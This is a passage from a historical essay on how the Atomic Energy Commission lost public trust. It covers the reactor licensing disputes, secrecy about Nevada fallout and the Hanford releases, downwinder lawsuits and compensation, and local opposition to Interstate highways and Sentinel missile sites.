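Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. General Electric and Westinghouse were selling complete plants at a loss to win the market, and nuclear plants did not pollute the air as coal plants did. Utilities were no longer buying reactors for national prestige. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, and utilities complained bitterly about delays.

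The boom coincided with the rise of the environmental movement. The movement's first big dispute with the AEC was over thermal pollution, the warm water that power plants release into rivers and lakes, where it can harm fish. Coal and oil plants also released warm water, though less per unit of electricity. The AEC said that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills to give it authority over thermal pollution unless the same rules applied to fossil-fuel plants, because it feared putting nuclear power at a disadvantage. Its legal position was sound and its argument about fairness had merit, but it was arguing on behalf of the industry it regulated.

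In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC-funded Lawrence Livermore laboratory, estimated that if every American received the radiation dose the AEC's rules allowed for the population, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000, and Gofman called the rules "legalized murder".

The AEC replied that the whole country could not possibly receive the dose permitted at a plant's fence, and that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from much higher doses. Most radiation experts agreed with the AEC that the danger was far smaller than the two men had estimated. In 1968 most plants had released less than 3% of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1% of that allowed in gases. The two sides disagreed partly because Gofman and Tamplin had based their calculations on what the rules permitted, while the AEC was describing what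 plants did.

But if plants could run so far below the limits, it was hard to see why the limits had to be so high. In 1971 the AEC proposed design objectives that would cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100. Many critics doubted that it would enforce them. A trusted regulator might have gained from such a change, but the AEC had defended the old limits for so long that the new ones looked like a concession.

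In 1969 the AEC also tried to win people over directly by setting up an internal task force on "public acceptance", making more films and sending commissioners to face critics in public. At a meeting in Burlington, Vermont, that September, the commissioners' speeches were long and technical, and one commissioner called the event an "utter disaster". Walker finds it ironic that the AEC responded to the charge that it promoted nuclear power too eagerly with a campaign that looked like more promotion.

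### Calvert Cliffs and the cooling hearings

The National Environmental Policy Act, the review law that the 2025 data center order tries to narrow, took effect in January 1970. The AEC interpreted it narrowly. It proposed to rely on other agencies' assessments instead of making its own, to consider the environment at a licensing hearing only if somebody raised the subject, and to postpone such reviews until March 1971. It believed that nuclear plants were better for the environment than coal plants, and it feared longer delays.

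Environmental groups sued over a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC had to rewrite its rules, which effectively halted licensing for a time. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, decided not to appeal. In October he told industry leaders not to expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles, and said it should be a referee serving the public.

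Schlesinger also inherited a problem with the emergency core cooling system, which floods a reactor with water if its normal cooling fails. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down and can melt if it isn't cooled. Engineers had counted on the thick containment building to hold the radioactivity in any accident, but in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that melting fuel in a large reactor might breach the building. Public safety then depended heavily on the emergency cooling.

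The AEC had not properly tested emergency cooling. It had moved money from research on ordinary reactors to the fast breeder, over the protests of its safety staff. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break that had caused the leak. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail, but the result surprised the researchers and raised doubts about the methods the AEC used to predict such an accident.

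The AEC tried to withhold the results, even from the Joint Committee, while it wrote interim safety rules. When the news came out, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group formed in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the new rules vague and meaningless. The AEC then agreed to public hearings, hoping to settle the question for all reactors at once.

The hearings began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They led to small but important changes in the rules and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about whether the interim rules were good enough. The AEC had often dismissed outside critics as wrong or biased, but it was much harder to dismiss its own engineers.

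The disagreement was damaging because the AEC had asked people to rely on its expertise. Brian Balogh's history *Chain Reaction* draws on the AEC's internal memoranda. As the bookseller Powell's summarizes its broader argument, Americans came to depend on experts after the Second World War, the experts turned that authority into political power, and both declined in the 1970s. The cooling hearings fit this account, since public disagreement among experts weakens a regulator that relies mainly on their authority.

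### What polls can show

The polls Walker cites did not ask whether people trusted the AEC. They asked about nuclear power, and the wording varied:

| Year | Subject | Favorable | Unfavorable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 | Fear of a nuclear plant in one's community | 69% had no fear | 20% |
| 1960 | Using atomic power to make electricity | 64% | 6% |
| 1967 | A nuclear plant in one's area | 62% | Not given |
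| 1969 | Nuclear power in one's area | 50% | 27% |
| 1971 | A nuclear plant in one's area | 44% | 30% |

Support fell by 18 points between the 1967 and 1971 surveys, which asked similar questions, so the decline looks real. However, more people still favored a local plant than opposed one. In a 1970 poll in Washington State, 6% strongly opposed nuclear plants, while 38% strongly opposed fossil fuel plants.

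The AEC's reputation may have fallen faster than support for nuclear power, since people can want nuclear electricity and still distrust the agency that regulates it. Evidence for this comes from court rulings, hearings and newspapers rather than polls. One college student, after listening to a government scientist debate a critic, said the scientist sounded good but "we can't believe him. He works for the government."

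### The breakup

People had suggested separating the AEC's two jobs since the Fermi dispute. The Joint Committee's staff rejected the idea then, mainly because it would be hard to find enough experts for an agency that only regulated. In 1961 the AEC gave its regulatory staff a separate director, and in 1963 it moved them to a different location. The regulatory and promotional staffs still answered to the same five commissioners. By the early 1970s opponents were comparing the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse.

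Distrust was only one reason for the split. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and, presumably, do it faster. A Senate committee report described the bill's purposes as bringing scattered federal energy research together and improving nuclear regulation. Critics who wanted a stricter regulator and utilities that wanted a faster one could therefore support the same law.

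President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. As Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*, the act split the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over research and development. Both opened on January 19, 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The law removed the promotional duty from the regulator, but the NRC inherited the AEC's unresolved safety questions and much of the suspicion directed at that agency. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 then damaged the NRC's own credibility.

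### Where the distrust came from

The record supports only a rough ranking of the causes of the AEC's loss of trust. Commercial promotion explains most of the decisions that damaged the agency. The environmental movement and the Vietnam War explain much of the timing of the damage. The race argument helps explain why one agency both promoted and regulated atomic energy.

The case against commercial promotion is strong because the officials' reasons are on record. They withheld the accident study, resisted rules on warm water discharges, read the environmental law narrowly and rushed the cooling rules for fear of slowing the industry. Walker writes that the AEC "sabotaged its own credibility" by putting growth ahead of safety questions. Yet its staff often defied the industry. They refused to allow reactors in the middle of cities, and their objections helped stop plants near earthquake faults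 in California, though critics mostly ignored these decisions. The dual mandate did harm even when the AEC was strict, because it gave people a reason to doubt every decision that favored a company.

The wider public mood also affected trust in the AEC. The Fermi dispute had most of the features of later ones, including hidden expert doubts and a chairman who seemed to have made up his mind, but it hardly affected public opinion in the 1950s. By 1970 trust in the whole federal government was falling, and Walker attributes part of the AEC's trouble to this disillusionment. National Academies researchers also stress that only some causes of opposition to nuclear power are specific to it. A separate regulator would probably have lost some trust in those years too, though less through its own actions.

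The race argument appears most clearly between 1953 and 1956, when it justified the dual mandate and made the AEC impatient for results. After that it fades from the disputes. By the late 1960s officials were defending nuclear power as a source of clean electricity for a country that might run short. Fear of the Soviet Union had helped create the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power, but the duty outlasted that fear and continued for ordinary commercial reasons.

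It is unclear how much of the AEC's secrecy came from its military origins. An agency used to guarding weapons data may come to treat every awkward report as a secret, but civilian agencies also hide embarrassing drafts. The weapons program affected the public more clearly, because radioactive fallout from nuclear tests made people afraid of radiation from any source. The AEC had allowed low-level radioactive waste to be dumped at sea for more than a decade, but the practice became controversial only after the fallout debate. The first widespread protests against nuclear plants, in New York City and at Bodega Bay in California, followed in 1963.

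## Secrecy about nuclear testing and its victims

The AEC's weapons program damaged trust more slowly than its reactor decisions did. Officials kept much of the program secret because the Soviet Union might use the information. The secrecy also hid the program's effects on people nearby, and officials had told many of them that they were safe. When the files came out decades later, residents could compare those assurances with what officials had known at the time.

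The delay in informing people also caused harm, because people who don't know they are being exposed to radiation can't throw away contaminated milk, and thirty years later they can seldom prove how much radiation they received.

### The Nevada tests

President Harry Truman created the Nevada Test Site in December 1950. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb the year before, and American troops were fighting in Korea. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) already tested bombs in the Pacific, but that range was far from its laboratories, and the war threatened the range's security. According to the appeals court opinion in *Allen v. United States* (Logan, 1987), the AEC exploded more than 100 bombs in the open air in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. For each test, it adopted one plan to protect the public and another to inform them.

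People could see the nuclear tests from Las Vegas, but the AEC played down the fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion throws up and the wind carries away. In January 1951 it distributed handbills telling people near the site to expect no danger outside the boundaries. A 1957 booklet advised residents "not to be worried about fall-out". Few people could judge such claims. *1945–1964 WHO's Right to Health?*, a history of radiation and public health, reports that only 17% of Americans knew what fallout was in 1955. Two years later, 52% thought it was dangerous.

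On May 19, 1953, the AEC fired a bomb code-named Harry, with about twice the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. The wind carried its fallout east over St. George, a small town in Utah. *'Dirty Harry' Put Radiation Needle Off the Dial*, a newspaper article (Bauman, 1990), reports that the meter used by Frank Butrico, the AEC's monitor in the town, could not register all the radiation. Officials told residents to stay indoors for a few hours. Joseph Lyon, who studied leukemia in southern Utah, later said that about 80% of the county's exposure came that day and in the following week.

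Much of the danger came from radioactive iodine-131, which settles on grass, passes through cows into milk, and collects in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. Children are especially vulnerable because they drink more milk and have smaller thyroids. In a separate opinion in the Allen case, Judge Monroe McKay repeated the trial court's finding that the AEC had chosen not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern". Soviet analysts would probably have learned little of military use from the iodine levels in Utah milk.

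### The sheep

Ranchers noticed the damage first. During Harry and an earlier test that spring, 11,710 sheep were grazing between 40 miles north and 160 miles east of the site. By the end of the summer, 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs had died. Two of the first veterinarians to investigate, Robert Veenstra and Robert Thompsett, concluded that radiation had contributed to the deaths. But in January 1954 the AEC announced that fallout was not responsible.

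The ranchers sued in 1955, and the Bulloch family's case went first. Judge A. Sherman Christensen found that the AEC had carelessly failed to warn the herders. But he ruled for the government in 1956 because the experts seemed almost unanimous that fallout had not harmed the sheep.

Congressional hearings in 1979 brought out files that the ranchers had not seen, and they returned to the same judge. In his second ruling, Christensen (1982), in *Bulloch v. United States*, set aside his own judgment and found that government representatives had committed fraud on his court. Three years later an appeals court, in an opinion by Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, reversed him. The two courts drew opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence:

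| Evidence | Christensen, 1982 | Appeals court, 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments at the AEC's Hanford plant, in which ewes ate radioactive iodine | The AEC withheld a report on lambs that were stillborn, small or too weak to stand, like the Utah lambs | The data were public by 1953, and the Utah ewes lacked the thyroid damage seen at Hanford |
| Radiation doses | Officials put the dose at no more than 5 roentgens (a unit of radiation), though information in their own report pointed to 30 to 100 | The ranchers had the same basic data, and officials had revised their estimates only upward |
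| Veterinarians' opinions | An Army veterinarian working with the AEC pressed two colleagues to recant | Opinions changed as the investigation went on, and witnesses denied any pressure |
| Written answers to the ranchers' questions | Deliberately evasive and untrue | Not misleading, because the ranchers already had the background data |

The third row draws on letters from Bernard Trum, the Army veterinarian. He wrote to Veenstra that ranchers were about to sue and that he did not want the Army's veterinarians to be divided. He also sent Thompsett a "model letter" withdrawing Thompsett's original opinion, which Thompsett signed with minor changes. The government's answer in the fourth row depended on the word "now." The ranchers had asked whether anyone had concluded that fallout was a possible cause, and the government answered that it knew of no one who had "now" concluded that.

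Judge Christensen found no central conspiracy or motive of personal gain. He concluded that officials wanted to keep lawsuits and public opinion from obstructing nuclear tests they thought the country needed. This is the clearest judicial finding that a security motive led officials to mislead a court, but its authority is limited because an appeals court reversed his ruling. The appeals court also defined fraud on the court narrowly, as corrupting a judge or the judicial process, which excludes ordinary false statements.

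Neither ruling settled whether fallout killed the sheep. The appeals court accepted expert testimony that cold weather, malnutrition and disease had killed them, and noted that the losses began before the Harry test. Two scientists who recalculated the doses supported the government's low estimate. Harold Knapp, a former AEC analyst, started from different measurements and concluded that fallout was the cause. The ranchers could also object to how the AEC had treated them, whatever killed the animals. In Intermountain Histories' *Bullock v. United States*, McRae Bulloch asks why officials gave no warning if they knew the tests would hurt people.

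### Cancer and immunity

A cancer caused by fallout usually looks like any other cancer, so scientists can estimate how many extra cases the tests caused but can rarely tell which patients were affected. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers in the United States, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. Most would occur in people who were under 20 during the tests. The range is wide because both the doses and the risk at each dose were uncertain. Thyroid cancer is usually treatable, so the number of deaths would be far smaller.

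By then the "downwinders", people who lived downwind of the test site, had lost in court. Stranaham writes that before their trial, a federal task force had concluded that fallout had probably caused a small number of illnesses and deaths, and had urged the government to accept responsibility. The White House disbanded the task force, and the government fought the case.

In *Allen v. United States* (Jenkins, 1984), the trial judge combined the claims of 1,192 plaintiffs and tried 24 of them as samples. He heard 98 witnesses and read newly declassified memoranda. Nine of the sample claims succeeded, 14 failed and one remained undecided.

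The government appealed the nine judgments against it and won on immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence much as they would sue a company. But the Act exempts any "discretionary function", meaning a decision that the law leaves to an official's judgment, even when the official abuses that discretion. Congress had told the AEC to protect public health but had not specified how. The AEC had written its own safety plans, and the plaintiffs could not show that its staff had broken any specific instruction in them.

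The appeals court therefore did not need to decide whether the AEC had been negligent or had caused any cancers. Logan wrote that the plaintiffs were "probably correct" that the government could have made better plans, but that it had weighed public safety against national security and judges should not reopen that choice. The ruling favored vague safety rules, because officials could not be held liable for skipping a milk test they had never required.

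McKay agreed with the outcome only because of recent Supreme Court precedent, and compared it to the old rule that "the king can do no wrong". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988. The downwinders had learned from government files that officials had limited monitoring and warnings, but the courts would not hold the government liable.

### The release at Hanford

Officials in Nevada took risks with fallout to test bombs. Officials at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive gas in 1949. The fullest account is the *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a panel that President Bill Clinton appointed in 1994.

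The Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off, but the Hanford plant's emissions were too clean to practice on. So on December 3, 1949, Hanford processed uranium fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and switched off the scrubbers that normally removed most of the iodine. This released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Justice for Downwinder Communities in Washington* compares this with about 15 curies in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

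Staff called the test the Green Run. The weather was unsuitable, and the gas hung over the area for days. Contamination on plants reached up to 400 times the level that officials then thought could injure livestock. The advisory committee judged the health effects "quite limited", partly because the readings soon fell. The Green Run released only about 1% of what Hanford released in its worst years, 1945 to 1947, when it was rushing to make plutonium.

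Officials kept these larger releases secret too. In 1946, a Hanford biologist named Karl Herde visited nearby farms with two security agents who introduced him as "Dr. George Herd" of the Department of Agriculture. He told the farmers he was testing an instrument that measured animals' health, but he was measuring radioactive iodine in the animals' thyroids. He recorded the high readings when the farmers were not looking.

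The public learned of the releases in 1986, after years of pressure from local campaigners. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *HTDS Guide*, the documents showed for the first time that substantial radioactivity had left the site.

### What officials knew

The officials' defenders can point to a real threat, since the Soviet Union had the bomb and the United States did not know how much plutonium the Soviets were making. The advisory committee found it difficult to argue with secrecy about the purpose of the Green Run, because the Soviet Union could have changed its plants to avoid detection if it had known. Also, nobody in 1949 understood that children got iodine-131 mainly through milk. Hanford's managers were not generally reckless, and had cut daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak. Christensen himself warned against judging the 1950s by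 the cynicism of a later time.

The threat explains some kinds of secrecy better than others. The committee separated three things a government might hide: that people face a risk, why it is exposing them to that risk, and the technical means. Bomb tests showed that a government could announce an explosion in advance and still keep the weapon's design secret. At Hanford, officials hid the risk, the reasons for it, and the technical means.

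Other documents show reasons for secrecy unrelated to the Soviet Union. Between 1949 and 1952 the Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive metal over a Utah proving ground in 65 tests of prototype weapons. One of its safety advisers worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would find the contamination and publicize it. A briefing for Truman called the risk negligible but warned of an "adverse public reaction". Mark Goodman, who studied such releases for the committee, found no sign of a security motive for keeping these tests from nearby residents. He also reports that the AEC's insurance branch gained a formal role in declassification decisions to protect the agency and its officials from lawsuits.

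Officials sometimes had more than one motive for secrecy. In 1954, Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to public fishing. Officials feared bad publicity, and also that contamination figures would let the Soviet Union work out how much plutonium the plant produced. They gave the public no figures and no warning for many years.

Scientific uncertainty can excuse a wrong estimate, but not a confident assurance from people who knew they were unsure. In 1948 the chairman of an AEC working group wrote that the risks were so uncertain that "no limit short of zero" was satisfactory for the time being. After the Green Run, Parker called the danger to staff negligible but said that his safety department would resist a repeat. The AEC had the Hanford lamb results by 1952, before the Harry test. These documents show that officials expressed much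 more doubt to one another than to the public, though they don't prove that officials knew how many people would fall ill.

### Whom residents believed afterward

Most of what researchers know about residents' trust comes from testimony, which tends to attract people with the strongest grievances. It consistently shows that disclosure made people doubt later information as well as the old assurances. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments heard from residents in Spokane in November 1994 and found that the government had lost credibility as a source of information about risk. Tom Bailie, who lived on a farm near Hanford, showed the committee a "death mile" on a map. He said that every family there that drank the water and milk had suffered thyroid problems, cancer or handicapped children. The committee doubted that any federally funded study, however well conducted, would convince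 people like him.

Congress had by then ordered such a study. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle examined more than 3,400 people who had been small children near Hanford during the largest releases. They found no link between the participants' iodine doses and thyroid disease, and announced in 1999 that downwinders should feel "reassured". The announcement drew heavy criticism, according to The Spokesman-Review. A downwinder named Pritikin, who had lost both parents and a brother to thyroid-related cancers, said she "fought back" when she heard the news.

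The committee had predicted this reaction, but secrecy was not the only reason for it. The researchers had offered reassurance before other scientists reviewed the draft, and an official at the CDC, which paid for the study, admitted to being under pressure to release it. An opinion article in High Country News objected that 38% of the people interviewed had no parent or close relative who could say how much milk they had drunk as children, and that the study had no unexposed comparison group. The first objection is serious, because errors in estimating doses can hide a real effect. The second is weaker, because comparing people with high and low doses is a standard way to look for an effect. A person who has lost most of her family might also reject a finding of no harm even if the government had never lied to her.

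Residents did not turn against doctors in general. The Northwest Radiation Health Alliance, a group of doctors and scientists, surveyed 800 downwinders and reported more illness than expected. People who already suspected harm had the most reason to answer, so the survey is much weaker evidence than the federal study. It appealed to residents partly because of who ran it. The Seattle researchers who ran the federal study had taken no part in the secrecy, but they were funded by the government that had kept the secrets.

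Patients sometimes had to tell their doctors about the exposure. *Request for Medical Evaluation for Past Exposure to I-131*, a form for people exposed to iodine-131, starts by explaining why the patient has come and what happened at Hanford.

*Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), a notice from the American Institute of Physics, quotes the advisory committee's overall judgment that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. The committee reached that view two years before the National Cancer Institute's estimate, so the comparison is less certain for the Nevada tests than for the Green Run.

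### Compensation

Congress offered a partial remedy in 1990 with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which included an apology on behalf of the nation. Its sponsor, Representative Wayne Owens of Utah, had been one of the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Allen case. The act originally paid $50,000 to downwinders and $100,000 to uranium miners. Applicants had to show only that they had been in a listed place at a listed time and later developed a listed disease, not that radiation had caused it. This rule avoided the question that had made the lawsuits so hard, but a payment did not establish whether fallout had made the recipient sick.

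The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act expired in 2024, and the Justice Department stopped accepting claims. Congress revived and expanded it on July 4, 2025, in a large budget law. According to the department's official guide to the program, also titled *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, downwinders now receive $100,000, and the act covers all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico along with parts of Arizona and Nevada. Congress also added people who became ill after living near certain sites contaminated by Manhattan Project waste.

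By November 2026 the government had approved over 14,000 of more than 67,000 claims under the revived law and awarded more than $1 billion, according to the Justice Department (2026). WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026) shows how many claims were still waiting a month earlier. The department's announcement described the recipients as people who faced a greater risk of disease "to serve the national security interests of the United States". This is much franker than the AEC's assurances in the 1950s, but many of the people who heard those assurances died before the announcement.

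People near the world's first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, waited 80 years to be covered by federal compensation. *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model*, a study of that test, reports that officials did not warn nearby residents, including a family 12 miles away, or tell them the truth immediately afterward. The 1990 act paid the sheep ranchers nothing. Deseret News' *Justice Still Eludes Sheep Ranchers* (1990) reports that a House committee removed their payments from the bill, and Owens said Congress did not want to deal with the sheep.

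Others are still waiting for compensation. In August 2026 James Moylan, Guam's delegate to Congress, introduced a bill to expand the program. According to *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026), written for Ploughshares, a foundation that opposes nuclear weapons, the bill would raise payments to $150,000 and cover Guam, Montana, Colorado and the rest of Arizona and Nevada. It would also add communities around Hanford, which the 2025 expansion left out.

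## Highways, missiles and energy projects built over local objections

Most people downwind of the Nevada tests learned of the danger too late to object. Projects that need land are harder to hide, because residents see surveyors and maps, and owners get offers for their property. Between the 1950s and the early 1980s, local opponents fought three federal building programs that officials defended at least partly on security grounds: the Interstate highways, the Sentinel anti-missile sites and the shelters for the MX missile. A fourth plan, the Energy Mobilization Board, would have sped energy projects past the agencies and laws that slowed them, but it failed in the House of Representatives.

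| | Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | Sentinel, 1967–1969 | MX shelters, 1979–1981 | Energy Mobilization Board, 1979–1980 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security claim | Evacuating cities in a nuclear war, among other reasons | Stopping a Chinese missile attack | Saving American missiles from a Soviet first strike | Reducing the danger from interruptions in the oil supply |
| Who would bear the cost | City residents, often Black or poor | Suburbs beside the sites | Ranchers, Western Shoshone and small towns in Utah and Nevada | States, and people living near energy projects |
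| Formal say | One public hearing, then two from 1968 | An Army meeting, after Congress had approved buying land | Environmental studies and Senate hearings | Only through Congress |
| How opponents fought | Protests, lawsuits, pressure on Congress | Protests, the press, pressure on Congress | An alliance of groups that rarely worked together, and finally the Mormon church | Lobbying and votes in Congress |
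| Result | Park protections, housing rules, more hearings, money for transit | Sites moved away from cities | Shelter plan cancelled | Bill killed |

### How much defense mattered to the Interstates

Historians give defense a smaller part in the creation of the Interstates than their official name, adopted in 1956, suggests: the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways. Arcadi's *Partisanship and Permanence* notes that Congress had approved a 40,000-mile network in 1944, before the Cold War, partly to "serve the national defense", but had not funded it. The 1956 law put "defense" in the title, added 1,000 miles and committed the federal government to 90% of the construction cost. Members of Congress fought mainly over how to raise the money. Republicans wanted to borrow it, while Democrats wanted to tax fuel, tires and other things drivers buy, and the Democrats won.

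Officials did make a serious security argument for the highways. *Original Intent*, Weingroff's history for the Federal Highway Administration, quotes President Eisenhower's 1954 warning about the "appalling inadequacies" of the roads if an atomic war came. The next year a committee under Lucius Clay, a retired general, reported that at least 70 million people would have to leave target areas in an attack, and called the highway network vital to civil defense. But Eisenhower listed war last, after road deaths, traffic jams, clogged courts and the cost of moving goods. In private he also wanted a public works program that he could speed up in a recession. His economic adviser Gabriel Hauge called this "the fundamental purpose of the plan in the initial instance".

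The security argument was not enough to pass the highway bill in 1955, when the House rejected every version because members could not agree on how to pay for it. Congress passed the law a year later with a tax plan the highway lobby would accept. The 90% federal share also had a reason other than security. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate Frequently Asked Questions*, governors had told Eisenhower that they did not want to raise state taxes for a national program.

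The highway planners were probably not thinking mainly of war, since they began building bridges without asking whether missiles would fit under them. In 1956 state and federal road engineers settled on a clearance of 14 feet, which the Defense Department had twice called adequate for most of its vehicles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the department asked for 17 feet so that trucks could carry large equipment such as the Atlas missile. The two sides compromised in 1960 on 16 feet, and in cities on only one route. Michigan then had to jack up an overpass near Lansing.

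The Federal Highway Administration concludes that military needs alone could not have justified the expense of the interstate highways. As a civilian agency, it may prefer that account. Arcadi notes that the Army still describes nuclear defense as a key factor in the design. The Army's view has some merit, because its planners had believed since the 1920s that roads good enough for civilians would mostly serve soldiers too, so they had little reason to ask for special features. Even so, defense seems to have been a supporting reason for a program that mayors, governors and road builders already wanted.

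### The freeway revolts

Eisenhower had pictured a rural network like the German autobahn and did not learn until around 1959 that the plan also ran highways through cities. By April 1960 he had heard that the published maps of the urban routes were a prime reason Congress had passed the law, and he let the routes stand. Cities wanted them mainly to relieve traffic. When a senator asked about evacuation in 1955, the mayor of Kansas City replied that "we need it every day". But Clay's committee had said that evacuation needed urban connections too, so the security argument helped justify the urban routes, which did the most harm.

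*The Interstates and the Cities* (Mohl, 2008) reports that one interchange in Miami took 40 blocks, including the Black business district and the homes of some 10,000 people. Expressways in Cleveland displaced about 19,000 people by the early 1970s. *Concrete Leviathan* (Arcadi, 2023) reports that displacement nationwide peaked at 200,000 people a year in the late 1960s.

City leaders had partly invited this. Bernard Hillenbrand, of the association that represented American cities, wrote in 1956 that officials would "for obvious reasons" want the routes to run through slums rather than their finer districts. The people in the way had little say, since state highway departments chose the routes and federal engineers usually backed them. The law required a public hearing, at which local officials described the project and asked residents for their views. States had no duty to help displaced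 families move until July 1965.

The first freeway revolt began in San Francisco in the late 1950s, and by the mid-1960s there were revolts in several dozen cities. In Baltimore, 35 neighborhood organizations, Black and white, formed the Movement Against Destruction. A coalition in Washington called freeways "an instrument of war against the urban population". In June 1967 Francis Turner, who ran the federal Bureau of Public Roads, told his superior that officials used to expect opposition to disappear once they had made a final decision. Now opponents demanded new decisions even after the state had signed the construction contracts.

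Defense had almost dropped out of the argument by then. When Turner defended urban freeways in a 1968 speech, he cited the public's growing demand for mobility. The revolts are therefore weak evidence about how people react when officials say the nation's survival depends on a project, but much better evidence about what happens when a national program gives the people in its path only a hearing.

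### Parks and neighborhoods

Congress began to yield to local objections in 1966. Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas, angry about an expressway planned through Brackenridge Park in San Antonio, added a clause to that year's highway law to protect parks and historic sites. The law that created the Department of Transportation (DOT) repeated the protection. Under it, the secretary could approve a route through a public park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the project included "all possible planning" to limit the damage.

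In a case from Memphis, the Supreme Court decided how much force those words had. The state planned to run Interstate 40 through Overton Park, a 342-acre park with a zoo and an old forest. The road would have destroyed 26 acres. The secretary approved the route without explaining why no alternative would work. When residents sued, the government defended the choice with affidavits written for the lawsuit, and two lower courts accepted them.

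In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Marshall (1971), writing for the Court, rejected the government's argument that "prudent" let the secretary weigh the park against cost and disruption. On those grounds, he wrote, the park would nearly always lose, because the public already owns it and nobody lives there, and Congress would not have needed to pass a law. Judges still could not replace the secretary's judgment with their own, but they had to give the decision "a thorough, probing, in-depth review" based on the records he had when he made it.

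Congress had told the secretary of transportation exactly what he had to rule out, so a judge could check whether he had. The downwinders in the Allen case were suing for damages under a different law and had no such precise instruction to rely on.

Arcadi thinks the gains were narrow and unequal. He compares Overton Park with an earlier lawsuit over the same highway in Nashville, where a three-mile stretch threatened 234 Black-owned businesses, more than 80% of those in the city. The appeals court found no evidence of discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Flem Otey, one of the surviving grocers, estimated that he lost half his customers because of the road. After 1971 the law protected parks better than shops like his, and a road kept out of a park may well go through a neighborhood instead. Marshall partly acknowledged this when he noted that a route through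 a park doesn't take anyone's home.

States could also avoid the park rule. Mohl writes that DOT changed the San Antonio route that would have bisected the park, but the Federal Highway Administration says the state's congressional delegation obtained a clause in 1973 that ended the federal role in the expressway, so that Texas could build it without federal money or the conditions attached to that money. The agency's account is more convincing because it quotes the clause. In Memphis the opponents won outright, and the Interstate now runs around the city to the north.

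Other reforms helped people who did not live beside a park. From 1968, DOT required one public hearing on a highway's route and another on its design, and residents could appeal to Washington before construction started. Almost all state highway officials opposed the change. A law passed the same year required states to provide decent replacement housing before taking people's homes, though Mohl finds that there never seemed to be enough. In 1973 Congress let cities cancel a planned freeway and receive equivalent federal money for public transit.

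### Who deserves the credit

ACCESS Magazine, a transportation research magazine, argues that these reforms moved power toward citizens and local governments because the new laws gave opponents grounds to sue. Mohl thinks this leaves out the officials who were already on the protesters' side. Alan Boyd, the first transportation secretary, said in 1967 that the freeway revolts "have been a good thing" and hired an anti-freeway activist as a lawyer for the department. Critics expected his successor, the former highway builder John Volpe, to pave the country, but he cancelled more freeways than Boyd had.

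Both men could do this because of the positions they held. The Bureau of Public Roads had run its own affairs for decades, but from 1967 it answered to a secretary who was also responsible for railways, transit and parkland. The staff who regulated reactors at the Atomic Energy Commission still answered to commissioners who promoted reactors.

Alan Altshuler, a transportation scholar who served in the Massachusetts state government in those years, was less impressed. He thought highway supporters accepted the 1973 law because it returned the disputes to the cities and protected most of the highway money. Spending over the next three years supports his view. Transit received about $1 billion under the law, while highways received $19 billion. The protesters had won the power to stop a road, but they had much less say over what the government built instead.

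### Sentinel: missiles in the suburbs

People living near the Sentinel sites were among those the system was supposed to protect. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced it in September 1967 as a defense against the small number of missiles that China might have in the 1970s. Its interceptors would carry nuclear warheads. By January 1969 the plan included 480 long-range Spartan missiles, 192 shorter-range Sprint missiles and 22 large radars, according to *SMDC History*, an Army account (Lang, 2015).

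The Army's first Sentinel missile site was to be near Boston. Army Research and Development Newsmagazine's *Sentinel Site Set for Boston Area* (1968) described the site as "oriented to the Chinese Communist threat" and reported that Congress had authorized the Army to acquire the land from private owners and the state. One radar was planned for North Andover, 22 miles north of the city, and a launching facility for a National Guard camp.

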